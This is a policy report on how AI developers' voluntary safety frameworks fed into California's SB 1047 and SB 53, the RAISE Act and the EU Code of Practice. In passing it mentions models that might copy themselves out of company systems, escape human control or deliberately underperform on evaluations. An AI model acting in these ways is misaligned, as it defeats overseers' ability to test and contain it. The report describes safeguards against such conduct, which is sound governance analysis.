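# How leading AI developers' safety practices became law: SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

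## Voluntary safety frameworks and the hope that they would shape law

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if the tests find them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed. No law required these frameworks. Since 2025, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made parts of the practice compulsory for the largest developers, after the same companies lobbied over what the laws would contain.

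Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Their contents overlap a good deal, and the first version of Anthropic's policy shows the shared parts most clearly.

### What a framework contains

Version 1.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) sorts AI systems into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. The policy covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes. Level 1 includes chess programs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which is for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too weak or unreliable to matter much.

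Under Anthropic's capability thresholds, a model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate mass harm, compared with what a person could do with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic set the self-replication threshold at a 50% success rate across a list of test tasks. It set no number for misuse and was still developing the misuse tests with outside experts.

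Each level has its own safeguards. Anthropic promised that before training a level 3 model, it would have security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups would probably fail to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. A state should be able to steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic also promised not to release such a model unless world-class experts had tried to break its defences and failed to extract anything that would significantly help with catastrophic misuse. *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) stressed that this was a promise about the result. A promise only to run the test would have let the company release the model whatever the experts found.

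Under the pause commitment, if a model is about to reach a threshold whose safeguards are not ready, training stops until they are. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It aimed to have the tests give a warning about a sixfold increase short of the real threshold, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the threshold. If a test did give a warning and the safeguards were missing, staff would halt training and check for a false alarm. If the model had already passed the threshold, they would lock down the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

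In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. But even version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The paper concludes that all of the commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

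The rest of the policy covered governance. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to both every quarter and list any failures. Anthropic also promised to set up a channel for anonymous complaints by the time it reached level 3, and to publish test results where possible.

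Nobody outside the company could enforce any of this. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it also judged for itself that they posed minimal risk and changed the rule it had broken, lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

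### From one company to twelve

Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, with originating the approach. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government said it had also encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting that November. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

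In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says both came "within a few months" of its own policy, though Google DeepMind's came eight months later. The order of publication fits the claim that Anthropic's example influenced its rivals, but it fits almost as well with the view that ARC Evals and the British government influenced all three companies.

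Google DeepMind's document appeared days before the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced a common set of promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed on 21 May 2024, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text of the promises as archived by AGORA, committed each signatory to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme, a signatory would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Signatories also promised to assign staff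 and resources to meeting these commitments and to explain publicly any later change of approach.

The Seoul text spread the structure of Anthropic's policy, including a form of the pause commitment, to companies that had shown little sign of writing such a policy. It let each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

Four more companies have joined since, though not every signatory has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found nine recurring elements in these documents.

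| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
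| Set timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updates | 12 | none |

The count measures only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence scores the same as a detailed one. Even so, three of the twelve documents lack the capability thresholds that Anthropic's original design depends on.

More recent evidence suggests that some companies have expanded their frameworks but that the practice has not spread to new ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which reviewed nine developers, found no framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. By then, the law and the frameworks seem to have been shaping each other.

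### The race to the top, and its route into law

Anthropic calls the effect it hoped to have on rivals a "race to the top". In its 2023 announcement, it argued that if a company can't scale up its models until it has solved certain safety problems, it has a business reason to solve them. If every leading developer accepted the same condition, they would compete on safety research because they would need it to build their next models. Anthropic also hoped the document would be useful to policymakers.

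Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific about law. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he told governments that such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He wanted companies to improve on one another's policies, and governments to build testing and auditing regimes from the best elements of each, with accountability and oversight. He did not want Anthropic's text written into law because, as a first attempt, it was probably wrong in places.

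Others shared Anthropic's hope. At Seoul the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped its safety policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, and that over time these "would become voluntary industry standards or go on to inform AI laws". The second possibility matters because a law can bind developers that decline to adopt a voluntary standard.

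Anthropic counts this part of the theory as a success. It writes that three measures have started to require developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk: SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers; New York's RAISE Act; and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The result is narrower than the one Amodei described in 2023, when he spoke of testing and auditing.

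By the same account, lawmakers borrowed the form of the frameworks, but the capability thresholds in them persuaded few people. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. In practice, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic wrote that government action had been slow and that safety had gained no real traction at the federal level in the United States.

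All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own influence, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Others broadly agree with it. Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules, but they credit the frameworks as a group and assert the link without tracing how any provision was drafted. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, thought the policy was probably a substantial catalyst for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, the Seoul commitments and SB 1047, an earlier California bill. The same commenter thought Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly, because it did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to pause in practice. The laws' resemblance to the frameworks is good evidence that lawmakers drew on an existing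 practice, but much weaker evidence about whose version they drew on, since by mid-2024 the same ideas were available from METR and in the Seoul text.

### What a law can take from a framework

A framework can "become law" in at least three senses, which differ greatly in what they require of a company.

Lawmakers can require developers to have a safety framework and publish it. Such a requirement covers companies that would otherwise publish nothing and lets outsiders compare promises, but it does not by itself oblige developers to keep them.

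Lawmakers can require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Companies still write their own rules, but an outside authority can then determine whether a lapse like Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 was a breach, and penalise it.

A lawmaker can instead decide at what level of capability a developer must act and which safeguards it must then have. Only this prevents a company from choosing an easy threshold. Companies' current thresholds differ. METR quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so help that people could get elsewhere counts for less.

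SB 53 is stricter about publication and compliance than about substance. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", but the developer sets those thresholds itself. The EU Code goes further on substance. Its signatories must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories still decide where to set the thresholds.

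How much a duty to comply achieves therefore depends on what companies have written. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for so young a field, and they measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For lawmakers, the wording of the frameworks matters more than the scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including pausing, and a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million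 for a developer that violates its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

A company that adopted the strongest practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median but still well short of the benchmark. Some of the gap is due to unsolved scientific problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points to a lack of clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk and for linking a model's capabilities to it. A legislature that wanted to set the thresholds itself would need methods that developers have not found.

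A duty to comply also gives a company a reason to promise less, or to make its promises in a separate document. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and maintains a separate voluntary policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

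## California's SB 1047, the vetoed attempt to mandate safety plans

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan and follow it. It would also have let a court decide whether they had taken enough care, so a company could not have protected itself simply by promising less in its plan. The bill passed at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

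### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on extra data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other similarly serious harms counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

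SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol" before training a covered model, publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm, the safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

A company with a frontier safety framework would have recognized much of this. Like Anthropic's policy, SB 1047 required a senior officer responsible for compliance, security measures before training and a channel for anonymous complaints. Senator Scott Wiener had also borrowed the developers' vocabulary before. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, described an earlier bill that would have required labs to "practice responsible scaling".

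The bill also went further than the frameworks, which had promised to halt training in some circumstances. It would have required a developer to build the means to promptly stop training a model and switch off every copy it controlled. The developer would still have chosen the conditions for a shutdown, and the duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded.

From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud providers would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' machines.

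The bill's liability rules departed furthest from the frameworks. They would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and required it to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decided for itself what risk was intolerable, but under SB 1047 a court could have disagreed with the company's judgment. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

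The comparison with other companies would have added some legal pressure to the race to the top, because if one developer adopted a stricter protocol, its rivals' protocols would have looked worse in court. But a company whose rivals had all written weak plans could have cited those plans in its defense. The bill made the comparison relevant but not conclusive.

The Attorney General could have sought a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million in SB 53. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to stop a violation before it did any harm.

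### Wiener's argument

Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the bill asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. He wanted this commitment written into law because a promise depends on the people who made it. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), he told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years, or what pressure for profit they would face.

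Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, gave the same outlet an example. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's safety process required. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. This is one former employee's account, but it describes the kind of lapse that companies are left to handle themselves when safety policies are voluntary.

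Wiener's description is accurate for the testing and most of the written plan, but not for the annual audits, the checks on cloud customers or the liability, none of which any company had promised.

### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It called the required protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Magic. Anthropic had applied its policy to two product launches, and considered the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

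Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to publish a safety protocol and to punish them for lying about it, but to let each company decide what the protocol contained. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to prescribe them, and admitted that its first attempt to apply its own policy had exposed many ambiguities. It also argued that if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer should share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Its reasoning was that a developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, and so has a duty to try.

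Three weeks later the committee amended the bill. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that the legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Yes |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Partly: an existing agency took over some of its powers, and a new nine-member board had to approve that agency's rules |
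| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: penalties became narrower, but a court could still order a company to stop any violation |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | No |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers and exclude contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No |
| Remove the final, open-ended category of critical harm | No |

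Others also asked for some of these changes. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the perjury clause and the new regulator's powers, and Wiener credited open-source advocates and others, along with Anthropic, for improving the bill.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote again, this time to Newsom. Amodei, who signed the letter, described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original". He thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he wasn't certain and didn't ask Newsom to sign it. Some companies still had no safety policy, he wrote, and nothing prevented those that did from misleading the public about their test results. He was still worried about the court orders. The audits also worried him, because the state would set binding rules for auditors, who would have to interpret vague language about reasonable care.

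### The opposition

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day in a letter to Wiener. It argued that the risk of AI helping to make weapons was a matter of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It also argued that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. OpenAI thought states should limit themselves to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

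Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This is nearly right, since the company objected to California agencies enforcing the protocols but hardly discussed their contents. He agreed that Congress would ideally act but doubted that it would. He also pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving elsewhere. As a federal alternative, OpenAI named three bills in Congress that would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to AI resources and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to write a safety plan.

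Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta said that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill required, and that the bill put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. Meta lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, and SB 1047 would have required it to take reasonable care over many of the modified copies. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments only weeks earlier, but those let it choose its own tests, and no court would judge the result.

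Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that startups would soon cross the $100 million threshold, that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, and that using AI to build weapons or attack computer networks was already a crime. It also complained that the fine-tuning rules applied no matter how little the fine-tuning cost. The legislature then set the $10 million minimum and dropped the perjury clause, but the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen still thanked Newsom for the veto. In September, after the amendments, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still objected to the liability, the customer checks and the shutdown requirement.

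Some of Newsom's fellow Democrats also opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to him on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

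Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still opposed it. They feared that it would discourage open-source development and that, if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could gain influence over the regulator. They did support the whistleblower protections and the public reporting.

### The veto

Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

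Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. The bill also applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that any solution had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

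Neither objection is an obvious reason to have no law. A bill that covered smaller models would have reached the startups that opponents wanted to protect. On the second objection, the blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has released an unsafe model, there is no way to enforce restrictions on how people use it. Newsom can't have objected to every size threshold, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power and adds a revenue test. In his veto message, he did not cite the audits, the shutdown requirement or the liability as reasons, but he warned against curbing innovation and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

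### The working group and the turn to disclosure

That September Newsom also convened a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group issued a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

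The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development, as Swift (2025) explained in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*. Its eight principles called for developers to reveal more about how they design and train models, and for independent assessment of the harm those models could do. Legislators could require these measures without first settling what a safe model is, which both Anthropic and the members of Congress had said nobody yet knew.

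Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around disclosure. His office presented both SB 1047 and SB 53 as ways to codify the companies' voluntary commitments. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

The working group's solution resembled one Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, that enforcement before any harm should mostly be about whether companies published their safety plans and were honest about them. But Anthropic had paired that with liability, and Amodei had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Independent checking proved harder to legislate than disclosure. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of a later bill that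 delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

### Whether companies resisted only new duties

Anthropic's letters partly support the view that AI companies accept legal duties they already meet and resist new ones. The company backed compulsory safety protocols after finding its own manageable, but tried to remove the customer checks and lengthen the deadline for reporting incidents. Meta's objections were also strongest where the bill would have changed its business most.

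OpenAI and Google had both published frameworks and signed the Seoul commitments, so they already did much of what the bill would have required, but they still opposed it. A company can follow a policy and still not want the Attorney General to enforce it, particularly if it expects to revise the policy later. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's position, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*.

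Anthropic's own policy did not include liability, yet the company asked the legislature to keep a narrower form of it in the bill. This was partly a trade, in which companies would accept liability for disasters in return for less state control beforehand. Anthropic also stood to lose less than its rivals. A company that already has a detailed safety protocol gains from a law that makes competitors write one, and gains more if courts compare the two.

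## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices well enough to write them into law. The European Union had the same problem, so its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets only a few broad duties for the developers of the most capable models. A separate Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

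### The legal chain

The Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

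Those duties do not specify how much testing would satisfy a regulator. European standards bodies usually supply that kind of detail, but Prović (2025) explains in *From Code to Compliance* that they can take years. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting of one. Prović works at the AI Office, but the paper is not an official account.

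The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code appeared. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

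Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict access to a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers.

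It is less clear how many companies the strictest rules cover. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed 5 to 15. Prović put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025, though one developer may have several. The drafters warned that there could be hundreds within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test than computing power. Otherwise, rules written for the leading developers would eventually cover many that are far behind them.

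### What signing gives a company

The European Commission promises in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the Code. It offers them less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

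CSET and *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (Henry Papadatos, AI Frontiers, 2025) both describe the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is obeying the law. The Commission's wording is weaker, and Article 55 reserves that presumption for companies that follow formal European standards. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show compliance, but the company must still do what it signed up to, and the AI Office can still investigate it. OpenAI, which signed the Code, asked California to treat signatories as meeting the state's requirements too.

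The Code has some influence even on companies that don't sign it. They have to persuade the AI Office that their own methods are adequate. Prović expects them to face closer scrutiny, and CSET points out that the Code shows them how much rigour the regulator is likely to expect.

### Safety frameworks that must keep up

Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter commit to adopting and carrying out a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The framework must set out when the company will test a model, its tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier, who is responsible, and how the company will update the document. Prović writes that this commitment mirrors the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, with a statement by the drafters.

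The Code requires some things that the early frameworks did not have. A company must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and justify the estimate. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model.

A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and list any failures and the reasons for them. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its overdue 2024 evaluations and then relaxed the rule it had broken. Under the Code, a signatory could still relax a rule, but it would have to record and explain the change and keep the framework state of the art.

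The chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. If one developer finds a much better way to test for a dangerous ability, its rivals' methods may no longer be good enough. This makes the race to the top a legal standard, more directly than the comparison between companies' protocols in SB 1047. But the AI Office would have to decide when one company's improvement had become the standard for everyone, and a rival could argue that a cheaper method worked equally well.

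The Code also extends a practice that Anthropic started with its Responsible Scaling Officer. A company can satisfy the governance rules by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and assigning the monitoring of that risk to at least one senior executive who does not also run research or product development.

### Identifying and analysing risks

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, it must write scenarios showing how the risk could lead to harm.

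According to AI Frontiers, no company's framework fully covered all four risks when the Code came out. Anthropic's did not deal with manipulation and was incomplete on cyberattacks, while Meta's left out loss of control. Papadatos had commented on drafts of the Code and thinks well of it, but these claims can be checked against the published documents. The Code prevents companies from leaving out any of the four risks that they find implausible or inconvenient.

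For each risk, the company has to test the model, work out how it could cause harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. Most companies had stopped at the first step, comparing test results with a capability threshold. A probability of harm would be more useful to a regulator, because a dangerous ability matters less if the safeguards hold or few people could exploit it. But the chapter accepts a label such as "moderate" or "critical" as an estimate, so a company can comply without giving a number. A stricter rule might have produced numbers that nobody could defend, since Anthropic had great trouble establishing whether its models had crossed a biological threshold.

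The rules on testing are more exacting. Evaluators must work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as people trying to misuse it would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They need enough computing power and adequate access to the model, which may include its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Cohere and xAI have both signed the chapter, but METR found no tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities in either company's framework.

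### Deciding what is acceptable

The Code still leaves the most consequential decision, the choice of risk tiers, to each company. Companies must choose their tiers in advance, however, and add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and improvements in the model after testing. Anthropic's first policy specified a numerical margin, whereas the Code requires only an "appropriate" one.

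A company that fixes its tiers in advance can still amend its framework just before it releases a model, but it must record the change and send the AI Office the new version within days. CSET argues that fixed tiers stop a company from adjusting its tolerance for risk at that point, which is a little too strong.

If a signatory judges the risks unacceptable, it may not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. This requirement is close to Anthropic's original pause commitment and to the promise that companies made in Seoul. METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Cohere, Amazon or xAI, so by signing the chapter all three accepted a requirement that their own policies had lacked. Anthropic has since dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy but remains a signatory to the Code,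 which contains a version of it.

The Code's version refers to proceeding with "development", release "and/or" use, but the specific restrictions it lists all concern release, so a company could argue that it may keep training a model while it improves the safeguards. The company also decides what risk is acceptable, so it never has to conclude that it must stop.

### Safeguards and security

The rules on safeguards add least to what companies were already doing. All twelve frameworks that METR examined had safeguards for released models. The chapter requires safeguards to withstand people who try to defeat them, but lets the company choose which to use. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse some requests and opening access in stages.

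The Code is much more specific about security. A signatory must name the attackers it means to keep out, and these must include a group about as capable as ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no prior access to the company. Anthropic had set a similar aim for its level 3 models, but without specifying a budget.

The chapter then lists measures, including encryption of stored model weights, limits on who can access them, background checks on staff and regular attempts by testers to break in. Companies can substitute others that serve the same purpose. Some measures require isolated environments to stop the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt from the security commitment, because an attacker would gain little by stealing them.

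### Model reports and outside evaluation

Before it releases a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report. This is the Code's counterpart to the system cards that developers publish with their models, but developers choose what to put in a system card. The chapter requires the Model Report to include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would fail. The report must also include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view. It must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company updates the report if its argument no longer holds, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

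Under the Code, the regulator receives far more information than the public, which may see little of it. AI Frontiers states that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, but the Code requires this only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company need not publish a report on a model that is no riskier than an earlier one that passed the process. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny.

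Under company frameworks, each developer had also largely decided for itself whether to involve outsiders. The Code requires companies to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company has made an early and genuine search for qualified evaluators, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception may apply often to risks that few people know how to test.

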